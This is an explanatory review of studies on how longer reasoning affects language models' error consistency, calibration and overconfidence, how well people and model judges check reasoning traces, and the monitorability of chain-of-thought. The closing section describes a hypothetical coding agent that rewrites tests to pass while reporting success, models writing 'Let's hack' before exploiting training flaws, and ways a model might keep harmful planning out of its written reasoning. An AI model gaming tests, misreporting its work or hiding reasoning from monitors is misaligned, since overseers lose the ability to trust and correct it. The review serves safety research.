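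The models wrote many rounds of reasoning under both conditions, so the number of rounds alone can't have caused the decline. The text the models could still read must have mattered. Metel and colleagues keep the shortest round because they expect longer ones to contain more flawed reasoning. But their method also leaves less text overall and keeps the question closer to the current round, and either change could help a model that is losing track of the question.

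There is evidence that flawed reasoning itself causes errors. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Feng and colleagues found that removing failed lines of reasoning from a trace made the model more accurate, and that these failures biased later steps. This suggests that confusion and length can reinforce each other, because a bad start makes the trace longer and the failed reasoning left in it then makes recovery harder.

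### Longer attempts are less consistent

Hägele and colleagues asked whether models make a different kind of error when they reason longer. They ran models at least 30 times on each question and divided the errors into bias, such as picking the same wrong option every time, and variance, such as scattering answers across the options. Their main measure is the share of total error that comes from variance, which can rise even when a model makes fewer errors overall.

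The study split a model's attempts at each GPQA question into those shorter and those longer than the median. The two groups were about equally accurate, but variance made up a much larger share of the errors in the longer group. The pattern was the same on SWE-bench, a set of software tasks, when the study divided attempts by the number of actions the model took.

The similar accuracy of the two halves need not conflict with the large gaps Hassid and colleagues found, because they compared the shortest and longest of 20 attempts and used different models. On the science questions, which both teams used, Hassid and colleagues' shortest attempts were at most 4 points more accurate than randomly chosen ones, while their longest were 5 to 13 points less accurate. Much of the association between length and error on these questions seems to come from a small number of very long attempts.

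Hägele and colleagues then gave the models larger reasoning budgets. Accuracy rose, and the share of error due to variance fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Asking for more reasoning therefore generally made errors slightly more consistent, even though errors were less consistent in attempts that happened to run long, so natural variation in length alone would have led to the wrong prediction. Hägele and colleagues suggest that larger budgets may give a model more chances to backtrack and correct mistakes, although developers don't publish how these settings work.

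The result also limits how far we can generalise from Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, in which forcing models to keep reasoning made their answers much more variable. A larger budget lets a model reason for longer, but usually doesn't require it to continue after it has settled on an answer.

Hägele and colleagues found that inconsistent errors grew in longer tasks, and they conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. Most of the tests had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues accept that consistent errors could dominate if developers trained a model toward a badly specified goal.

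Inconsistent errors have the practical advantage that they tend to cancel out. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. A user who sees a model reason for unusually long about a question can therefore ask it several more times and compare the answers. This helps whether the long reasoning caused the confusion or only resulted from it, but it won't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

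## Does more information or longer reasoning breed overconfidence?

A user who asks a model a question only once can't compare several answers, so she may have to rely on the model's stated confidence. Research on people gives reason for caution, because their confidence often rises faster than their accuracy as they learn more about a case. Some language models show a similar pattern when they reason for longer. In other experiments, though, reasoning has made models much better calibrated.

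### People with more facts

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians information about a case in stages. According to Collins, in *Additional information*, their accuracy soon stopped improving, but their confidence kept rising. Collins also describes horse-racing handicappers who predicted the same races several times, with more facts about the horses each time. They were right 17% of the time both with fewer facts and with all 40, but their confidence rose from 24% to more than 30%.

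Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, ran three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy. The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes one of them, in which college football experts predicted games without knowing which teams were playing. They made a prediction after seeing six statistics, such as each team's average yards gained, and another after every six more, up to 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67% and their confidence from 68% to 79%. The extra statistics may have helped a little, but overconfidence grew from 5 percentage points to 12.

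Overlap between the statistics could explain part of this. Suppose three statistics each favor the winner in 65% of games. If they were independent, a team favored by all three would win about 86% of the time. But teams that gain many yards also tend to score many points. If all three statistics measured the same thing, the team would still win only 65% of the time, and a forecaster who counted each one as independent evidence would be overconfident by 21 percentage points. Forecasters may also become overconfident because more statistics make it easier to find some that support the team they already prefer, as The Health Care Blog suggests.

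New information can also reduce accuracy. In *The illusion of knowledge*, Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007) asked people to predict professional basketball games from the teams' win records and the half-time score, and also told half of them the teams' names. Fans who were told the names became more confident but less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics and tended to bet on familiar teams against the odds. When betting real money, they earned less than fans who weren't told the names, yet still believed the names had helped. Recognizing a team can help people predict sports results, but these fans already had better information in the win records and half-time scores.

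More information doesn't always increase overconfidence. In a 1986 experiment, people estimated unknown quantities by giving a range they thought was 90% likely to contain the answer. Their ranges were too narrow, but less so when they had more information, because their predictions became more accurate and they also widened their ranges.

All of these experiments varied information, but the football experts and the handicappers also reconsidered each contest whenever they received new facts, so extra deliberation may have contributed to their confidence. Hall and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing people who knew the names with people who didn't. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence about thinking time alone. In that earlier work, people with more time to think became more confident even when their answers stayed the same.

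### Expected calibration error

Researchers often measure a model's calibration by its expected calibration error (ECE). They ask the model to state its confidence in each answer, group the answers by confidence, and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The ECE is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

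where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total.

Suppose a model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then answers another 50 with 50% confidence and gets 30 right. It is 10 points too confident in the first group and 10 points too cautious in the second, so its ECE is 10 points. Its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 70%, so comparing only those averages would not reveal either error.

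### Longer reasoning and higher confidence

Mei and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five sets of questions. On average, more reasoning made the models more accurate and better calibrated. On GPQA, the difficult science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered the ECE by 5.5. The ECE can fall even when models become more confident. If these models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, because with unchanged confidence the ECE would have fallen by the full 10.8. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose by much more.

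The researchers then looked only at questions that a model had answered wrongly at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the model's average confidence. Between low and high effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Both models became more confident in their wrong answers, which is a problem for anyone who acts on them.

Higher confidence in wrong answers doesn't show that calibration got worse overall. Suppose longer reasoning raises a model's accuracy on 100 questions from 60% to 70%. Its confidence rises from 60% to 67% on the 30 questions it gets wrong both before and after, and from 75% to 80% on the other 70. Average confidence then rises from 70.5% to 76.1%, so overconfidence, measured as average confidence minus accuracy, falls from 10.5 points to 6.1.

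Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, measured a different kind of confidence by asking models to guess how confident experts were in 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The reports label many findings as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers hid these labels from the models and scored the four levels from 0 to 3. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 6% overconfident on this scale without reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a budget of 384 reasoning tokens. On a similar set of judgments about what causes cancer, its overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

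These percentages describe how strong the model thought the scientific evidence was, not how sure it was of its own guess. If it guessed "high" for a statement that scientists had labeled "medium", it misjudged the scientists' opinion, but the statement may well be true. A model could make many such mistakes and still be well calibrated if it knew how often its guesses were right.

Accuracy also did not fall steadily as the reasoning budget grew. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right climate label 41.7% of the time without reasoning, 45.0% at its best budget, 35.7% at 768 tokens and 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The difference between no reasoning and the worst result is 18 statements out of 300, and chance probably exaggerates the gap between the best and worst results because many budgets were tried. When the model could search the web, its accuracy rose to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues attribute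 this to better evidence, but the published reports print the labels beside the statements, so some searches may have found the label itself.

### Guessing instead of declining

Whether a model chooses to answer also indicates something about its confidence. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 models factual questions without web access and told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

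More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models, but it made several of them more willing to answer. On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised the share of questions answered wrongly by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at lower reasoning effort. Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B instead gave fewer wrong answers when they reasoned longer, mostly because they declined more questions.

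Zhao and colleagues read gpt-oss-20b's traces to see how its reasoning led it to answer. In one example, the model had to say when a researcher received an honor. At low effort, it considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested "maybe in 2005", referred to a CV and a list of names that it could not look up, and eventually wrote that it was "fairly sure". Its answer was wrong. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe.

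They also measured where the wrong answer first appeared in each trace. On SimpleQA, it first appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort, and it then came up more often at high effort. They take this as further evidence that long reasoning reinforces an early mistake. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer first appeared after roughly three times as many tokens. A longer trace also has more room for repetition. The individual examples are better evidence that a model can treat its own repeated guess as support, but they don't show how often this is what makes a model answer.

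### What reasoning can't supply

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit on how much reasoning can help a model that has no access to new information. Let I be the amount of information about the right answer that the model acquired in training. Everything the model writes comes from what it learned, so its final answer can't contain more information than I, however long it reasons. If there are m possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, its chance of being wrong is at least

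1 − (I + log 2)/log m

For example, suppose a model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, so I is 0 and m is 365. By the formula, the chance of error is at least 88%. The true figure is 364 in 365, and no amount of reasoning will lower it.

This limit applies to accuracy but not to calibration. A model with no information about the birthday could still correctly assign its guess a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The theorem therefore explains why accuracy stays flat when the facts are missing, but not why some models become more likely to guess. Zhao and colleagues report that change but leave its cause open.

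One experiment tested the role of information by giving GPT-5 mini hard research questions with and without a search tool. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, the model wrote nearly 20 times as many tokens at the highest reasoning setting as at the lowest, but accuracy stayed the same and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. Deliberation alone may not explain the improvement with search, because a model that works for longer can also run more searches.

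### Reasoning that improves calibration

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, report the main evidence against the idea that longer reasoning breeds overconfidence. They compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning versions built on the same underlying models. Every model, including the non-reasoning ones, had to work step by step through six sets of questions and choose one of ten confidence ranges for each answer, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons.

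Greater accuracy can't explain all of this. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen was right 72.7% of the time and had an ECE of 4.2 points. Its non-reasoning relative, Qwen2.5-Instruct, was right 71.8% of the time but had an ECE of 12.9 points, and it chose one of the two highest confidence ranges for more than 80% of the questions. On NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its relative GLM-4 but had a lower ECE.

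Most of these pairs differ in their training as well as in how they reason, so Yoon and colleagues also tested a single model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on edited versions of its own reasoning traces. With the help of GPT-4.1, they removed one kind of content at a time, then asked the model again for its answer and confidence.

| What the model could read | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE |
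|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 15.0 | 45.7% | 35.9 |
| Full trace | 72.7% | 4.2 | 49.1% | 19.5 |
| Trace without its assessment of confidence | 72.2% | 6.3 | 49.4% | 18.7 |
| Trace without phrases such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 10.9 | 50.0% | 26.2 |
| Trace without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 16.1 | 50.0% | 34.1 |

The full reasoning trace cut expected calibration error by 10.8 points on TriviaQA and 16.4 on NonambigQA, while accuracy rose by only about 3 points on each. Nearly all of that benefit disappeared when the researchers removed the passages where the model considered other answers or backtracked. The passage where it explicitly assessed its confidence mattered much less.

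The edited traces kept only the steps that supported the final answer, so the model read a one-sided argument and unsurprisingly became overconfident. But Zhao and colleagues found one-sided arguments in gpt-oss-20b's traces too. Together, the two results suggest that reasoning improves calibration when it includes a search for ways the answer could be wrong and harms it when it includes only support for the answer.

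Two further tests fit this explanation. Yoon and colleagues stopped models once before any reasoning and at ten points along their traces. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as they went on, while the non-reasoning models showed no consistent improvement. The researchers also gave non-reasoning models three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's style of thinking, and their calibration improved too. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 15.0 points to 2.9.

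Simply making reasoning models think longer, by adding "Wait", did not reliably improve their calibration any further. The models also remained overconfident, rarely choosing a confidence below 55%. R1-Distill-Qwen got about half the questions right on NonambigQA, and its ECE there of 19.5 points is much better than 35.9 but still poor.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies probably disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mostly compared reasoning models with models that write a plainer chain of thought, while Mei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues varied how long the same reasoning models reasoned. Reasoning models could be better calibrated than other models and still stop improving, or get worse, when they reason for longer than usual. The failure of "Wait" to help is consistent with that. The climate results are harder to explain this way,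 because overconfidence grew between 0 and 384 tokens. In that test, however, the model was judging other people's confidence.

The effect also depends on the model, and the studies agree on this more than their titles suggest. Mei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both found that o3-mini became more overconfident or more prone to wrong answers at higher effort, while a Claude model changed little. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which declined more questions when it reasoned longer, is a smaller relative of the model in the table above. Training may determine whether extra reasoning makes a model express more doubt or answer more often. For example, a model has no incentive to decline if its training rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones.

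Overconfidence is more likely to show up when a model lacks the facts it needs. Longer reasoning can raise both confidence and accuracy if the model can work out the answer, as on GPQA, but any rise in confidence is a mistake if it never learned the answer. Missing facts don't always lead to overconfidence, though. R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning improved its calibration even on questions where its accuracy mostly didn't improve.

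How researchers ask about confidence also affects the results. A model told to answer only when sure has to set its own threshold for being sure, so it could answer more questions at high effort because that threshold dropped, even if its confidence did not rise. Asking for a percentage avoids this problem. Yoon and colleagues tried several ways of asking, including words without numbers and numbers without ranges, and the reasoning models were better calibrated with each one.

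Mei and colleagues also showed a model's trace to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to rate the answer. A neutral request slightly increased the average ECE on three hard sets of questions, while an explicit request to find flaws reduced it, most of all on SimpleQA. This again suggests that looking for errors helps more than thinking again. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident when it reviewed its traces, so the method needs testing on each model.

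Finally, a study that counts only wrong answers will make rising confidence look worse than one that counts every answer. The right measure depends on the use. A user who checks every answer below 90% confidence should worry most about wrong answers whose confidence rises above 90%, because she won't check them. Someone who combines thousands of probabilities, such as an insurer, cares more about calibration across all of them.

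### Forecasts of real events

The questions in these experiments on models have known answers. Forecasting is a harder test of calibration because nobody can look up the outcome. On the forecasting site Metaculus, AI systems now do about as well as skilled people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best AI forecasters with ten professionals on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals' team led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with a gap of 20 points in spring 2025.

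Metaculus scores forecasters on the probabilities they state, so a badly overconfident team would have struggled to do this well. But combining ten forecasts cancels some of their errors, so a single system may be less well calibrated than the team. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because AI forecasters can differ in their underlying models and the news they find.

To measure the effect of reasoning, an experimenter could give one model the same questions and news articles at several effort settings, record its probabilities and wait for the outcomes. If the model gives an 80% chance to events that happen 70% of the time, the experimenter would need about 140 independent forecasts at that level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test.

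Once she has such a record, she can correct for the model's overconfidence by reading its 80% as 70%. But the correction may apply only to the effort setting she used when collecting the forecasts. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, o3-mini gave the same wrong answers higher confidence at high effort than at low, so she would have to check the model's calibration again if she raised the setting.

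## Does reading the reasoning help a checker judge the answer?

A user who can't rely on a model's stated confidence can read its reasoning instead. Suppose a model calculates what a family will pay on a loan. If the user sees only the final figure, she can do little more than judge whether it looks plausible. If she also sees the reasoning, she can check whether the model used the right interest rate and redo the multiplication. She may also notice that the model tried two methods and got different results, which is a reason to doubt the answer.

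Reading the trace can also mislead the checker. If she mistakes 2% of sound steps for errors, she will find fault with 10% of flawless five-step traces and 64% of flawless fifty-step traces. Models often correct their own mistakes later in a long trace, so a wrong step doesn't prove that the final answer is wrong. A detailed argument may also persuade her to accept an answer she would otherwise have questioned.

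### Accepting right and wrong answers

The most direct test comes from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each of them eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgment. They were in five groups of 25, and each group saw something different alongside the answers.

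| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full trace accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. Wrong answers made up 41.9% of those they accepted, compared with 47.3% for the answer-only group. These results are more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. But each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so the increase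 in overall accuracy from 53.8% to 60.4% could be due to chance. Seeing arguments on both sides appeared to help people reject wrong answers, but that could also be due to chance.

The best choice also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model were right 90% of the time, and people still accepted right answers and wrong answers each at the same rate as before. They would judge 72% of its answers correctly with the full trace and 66% with arguments on both sides, but accepting every answer would make them correct 90% of the time. In practice, people would probably accept more answers from a model they knew to be reliable.

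Participants' feeling that a trace made sense was a poor guide to whether the answer was right. When they said the trace helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, although people who find traces unhelpful may also be more skeptical in general.

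*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations did clearer harm by making people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the model was wrong, people who saw an explanation answered only 17.2% of the questions correctly, fewer than people who saw none. A raw trace may do less harm because it can include hesitation that a finished explanation leaves out.

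### Finding planted errors

Researchers can also put a known mistake into a trace and see whether readers find it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one trace in which a model judged whether the behavior in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Readers noticed 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details, but only 39.4% of missing steps. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the traces that had none, so the 39.4% figure overstates how well they could notice a missing step.

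Confident phrases such as "without doubt" made readers less likely to report an error. A reader with a 50% chance of reporting one would have had about a 38% chance after seeing such phrases, yet people's stated trust in the model hardly changed. Moral questions often have no agreed answer, so this experiment tests whether people notice flawed reasoning, not whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones.

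Readers may not know which kind of trace helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people solutions in six formats and planted an error in some of the solutions. The problems involved arithmetic, logic or combining facts from several texts. The table shows the four formats that people liked most.

| Format | Chose it as their favorite | Sound traces wrongly faulted | Planted errors located |
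|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, followed by a solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The most popular format was much worse than an ordinary chain of thought for locating errors. But it led in popularity by only two people, and the series of smaller questions was as popular as the ordinary chain and nearly as good for locating errors. The false alarm rates are weaker evidence because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so the gap between 7.7% and 19.2% probably comes from about three judgments.

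Lim and colleagues had GPT-5 write a separate solution for each format, so the wording and length varied as well as the structure. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) kept the reasoning the same and changed only its presentation. They asked 125 students to check ten solutions to school arithmetic problems. One group read plain text, and the others used interactive displays that showed the solution as highlighted steps, lines of code or a diagram. Students judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly with plain text and 80.6% to 85.6% with the interactive displays.

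Those scores are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%. However, the students also had to identify the wrong step, and general suspicion would not have helped them do that. They found it 66.1% of the time with plain text and 85.2% with the diagram. The interactive displays also summarized the problem and color-coded its numbers, so several features could have contributed to the improvement. Structure seems more likely to help when it makes the existing steps easier to check than when it adds a plan that the reader also has to check.

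### Long traces

The traces in both experiments were short. Lim and colleagues used solutions that averaged about four steps, and Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues used solutions with four to seven. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens, including false starts and corrections.

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users about the difficulty of checking long traces and had them look for errors in an example. Several complained that traces were too long and had no summary. Others couldn't connect the conclusions to their reasons when the model corrected itself or changed direction. One participant looked for errors where the model kept going over the same point. These comments help explain why long traces are tiring to check, but they don't measure how many errors people miss.

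In response, Chen and colleagues built a tool that breaks a trace into sentences and links each conclusion to the statements it depends on. It checks facts through web searches and uses a logic program to test whether conclusions follow. Users can see where a suspected error occurred and which later steps relied on it. The tool flags a fact as a possible error whenever it finds conflicting evidence or none, so a person still has to decide whether each warning is justified.

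A summary of the reasoning may be easier to understand without leading to better judgments. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated how well they understood DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the median was 4.55 for summaries and 3.46 for raw traces. But in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read summaries judged no more answers correctly than those who read full traces. Raw traces can work well when the answer is easy to check. In *ReTrace* (2025), people who read them judged 17 of 18 easy answers correctly, although some participants became more doubtful after seeing a model check itself repeatedly.

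No published experiment appears to vary only the length of a reasoning trace and measure how well people judge the answer. The closest is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, in which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had models choose an answer, then write explanations of three different lengths, which they showed to 179 people. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. But the models wrote these explanations after choosing an answer, so they probably lacked the false starts that a reasoning trace can contain, and people might react differently to a long trace.

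Longer explanations can make checking easier or harder, depending on how they are presented. *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020) found that longer explanations helped people judge answers when they read the explanations on a screen, but made people less accurate when they listened to them. Readers can skip ahead or go back more easily than listeners can.

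Giving the checker more time might not solve the problem either. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent checking was barely correlated with their accuracy (0.10). But harder claims may have taken longer to check, so the weak correlation doesn't show that extra time was useless.

### The dilution effect

A long trace could also mislead its reader through what psychologists call the dilution effect. In Nisbett's study, social work students gave less weight to the relevant facts about a client when they were also given irrelevant ones.

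Something similar could happen to a person who judges a trace by her overall impression. If one step is wrong, 80% of a five-step trace still looks sound, compared with 98% of a fifty-step trace. The mistake can ruin the answer in either case, but it may worry her less in the longer trace. Someone who checks each step and follows the consequences of any error should be less vulnerable. An experimenter could test this by adding correct but unnecessary steps to traces with one known mistake and seeing whether people become more willing to accept the answer.

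### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, because human judges are slow and expensive. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested ten such models on factual and mathematical questions. Each judge saw the answer with or without its reasoning trace, and had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct, which counted as accepting it, and "uncertain" otherwise. The table shows results for 500 factual questions.

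| Model that answered | Judge | Accepted: answer only | Accepted: with trace | Judged correctly: answer only | Judged correctly: with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | Qwen3-8B | 57.8% | 88.0% | 58.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | GPT-4o | 44.0% | 41.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B (23.2% right) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 18.8% | 75.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% right) | Qwen3-8B | 46.6% | 94.2% | 75.8% | 50.6% |
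| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% right) | GPT-4o | 52.8% | 91.6% | 88.0% | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (46.4% right) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.8% | 69.8% | 90.0% | 55.8% |

When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote the answers, its traces misled weak judges but helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 reject wrong answers. However, Claude also rejected about 44% of the right answers after reading the traces, up from 9%. When the stronger model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers, its traces misled all six judges tested on them. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks plausible even when the answer is wrong. A judge that does well on a weak model's traces may therefore do badly on a stronger model's.

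Reasoning traces seemed to help weak judges on easy arithmetic, where Qwen3-8B's score as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But 94% of the answers were right, and with traces it accepted 99% of them. On 140 harder mathematics answers, half of them wrong, seeing the traces lowered its score from 67.9% to 57.9% and GPT-4o's from 95.7% to 90.0%.

To find out what sways the judges, Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant statements to Qwen3-8B's traces, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Putting them at the beginning cut the share of answers GPT-4o accepted from 48.6% to 18.4%, and putting them at the end cut it to 39.2%. Replacing one of the opening statements with a false one reduced acceptance further, to 13.4%, but adding more false statements had no consistent effect. The answers had not changed, so the judges were reacting to how coherent the trace seemed.

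The judges were told to say "certain" only when sure, which makes these results harder to interpret, because a trace might change how sure a judge thinks it needs to be. The judges also had to give a verdict immediately. A judge that first worked through the trace step by step might find more of the errors, but Tu and colleagues did not test this.

### Right answers with invalid reasoning

Even a checker who never misses a wrong step can misjudge an answer, because a model can write invalid reasoning and still answer correctly. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) studied this with artificial arithmetic problems. A program could check every step of the model's reasoning against the quantities each calculation should use.

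In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To find the number of organs per manatee, a solver should add the 21 glands to the 18 other organs. A trace that instead adds the number of manatees to the 18 organs gets the same total only because both numbers are 21. Since the arithmetic is correct, a checker would notice the invalid reasoning only by comparing the trace with the problem.

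The researchers first trained a small model entirely on valid traces. On problems with 15 operations, the most it had seen in training, only 0.5% of its right answers came with invalid traces. On problems with 23 operations, the share rose to 31.6%, and about half of those traces had no mistake that a checker could see without looking back at the problem.

Checking was still worthwhile. The model answered 58% of the 23-operation problems correctly, so a checker who accepted every answer would be right 58% of the time. If valid traces always led to right answers, a checker who accepted only answers with valid traces would be right about 82% of the time, and her only mistakes would be rejecting right answers.

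In a more extreme test, Puduppully and colleagues trained models on problems paired with their correct answers but with traces taken from other problems. These models still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, without ever writing a valid trace. Most of their correct answers were on short problems. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15. A model trained to answer without any trace did slightly better overall, at 87.6%. The swapped traces therefore seem to have contributed nothing to the answers, and a checker could not have used them to judge whether an answer was right.

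A trace can also help a model without making sense to a reader. The researchers trained another model on traces in which they had scrambled the words in roughly the first 30% of the sentences. The model learned to write scrambled openings, so none of its traces were valid. It still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. The names and numbers in the scrambled text, or the readable steps that followed, must have helped it calculate the answer.

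Puduppully and colleagues say their models are too small and artificial to support direct conclusions about the most advanced systems. They also point out that an invalid trace doesn't prove the model did no useful reasoning internally. But the model trained on valid traces had no incentive to hide anything, and it still produced less reliable traces on problems longer than those in its training data. A checker who has found a model's traces reliable on familiar problems would need to test them again on harder ones.

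## Is a model that reasons at length easier to oversee?

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, to make some software pass its tests. The agent could repair the software, or it could rewrite the tests to always pass. It would report success in both cases, but its reasoning might include a remark that the repair looked hard and that changing the tests would be easier. An overseer reads the reasoning for signs of what the model was trying to do, as well as for the wrong steps that someone checking only the answer's correctness would look for.

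### What a monitor looks for

A monitor is a person or program that checks a model's reasoning or actions for errors or misconduct. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies. A model's monitorability is how well a monitor can detect these problems in it.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call written reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They describe an automated monitor that reads each reasoning trace and flags suspicious ones so the system can block the response, replace it with a safer one or review it more closely. Misbehaving models have often been surprisingly explicit in their reasoning. Some wrote "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a training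 task.

A model's written reasoning may reveal its plans partly because models can't do some tasks without writing. Nearly all advanced language models are Transformers, in which the computation for each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Suppose a model can carry out at most 50 steps that each depend on the last while producing one token. A plan that takes 500 of these steps needs at least ten passes, and the intermediate results have to go through the text. If serious misconduct takes that much planning, some of the planning should appear in the trace.

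Korbak and colleagues also point out that models tend to write down reasoning even when they don't need to. A monitor can use this tendency, but it is less dependable than a need to write, because training could weaken it. Even when a model needs to write out some of its reasoning, a monitor might miss the harmful part, because the model might do that part without text and write only the harmless remainder.

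Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile because developers could lose it without meaning to. If training rewards only right answers, nothing in it keeps the reasoning readable. If developers grade the reasoning itself, for example for being short or inoffensive, a model may learn to write what scores well instead of the reasoning it uses to decide. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues advise developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them before training or releasing a model. They would still accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a much better-behaved model.

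### How much developers rely on monitoring

Developers now treat monitoring as part of their case that they can work with a model safely. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability "a core pillar of our safety cases". The company also relies on more than reasoning text. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system whose first layer is a set of probes that read a model's internal activations. The higher layers are a reviewer model, an investigative agent, further automated investigation and, finally, people.

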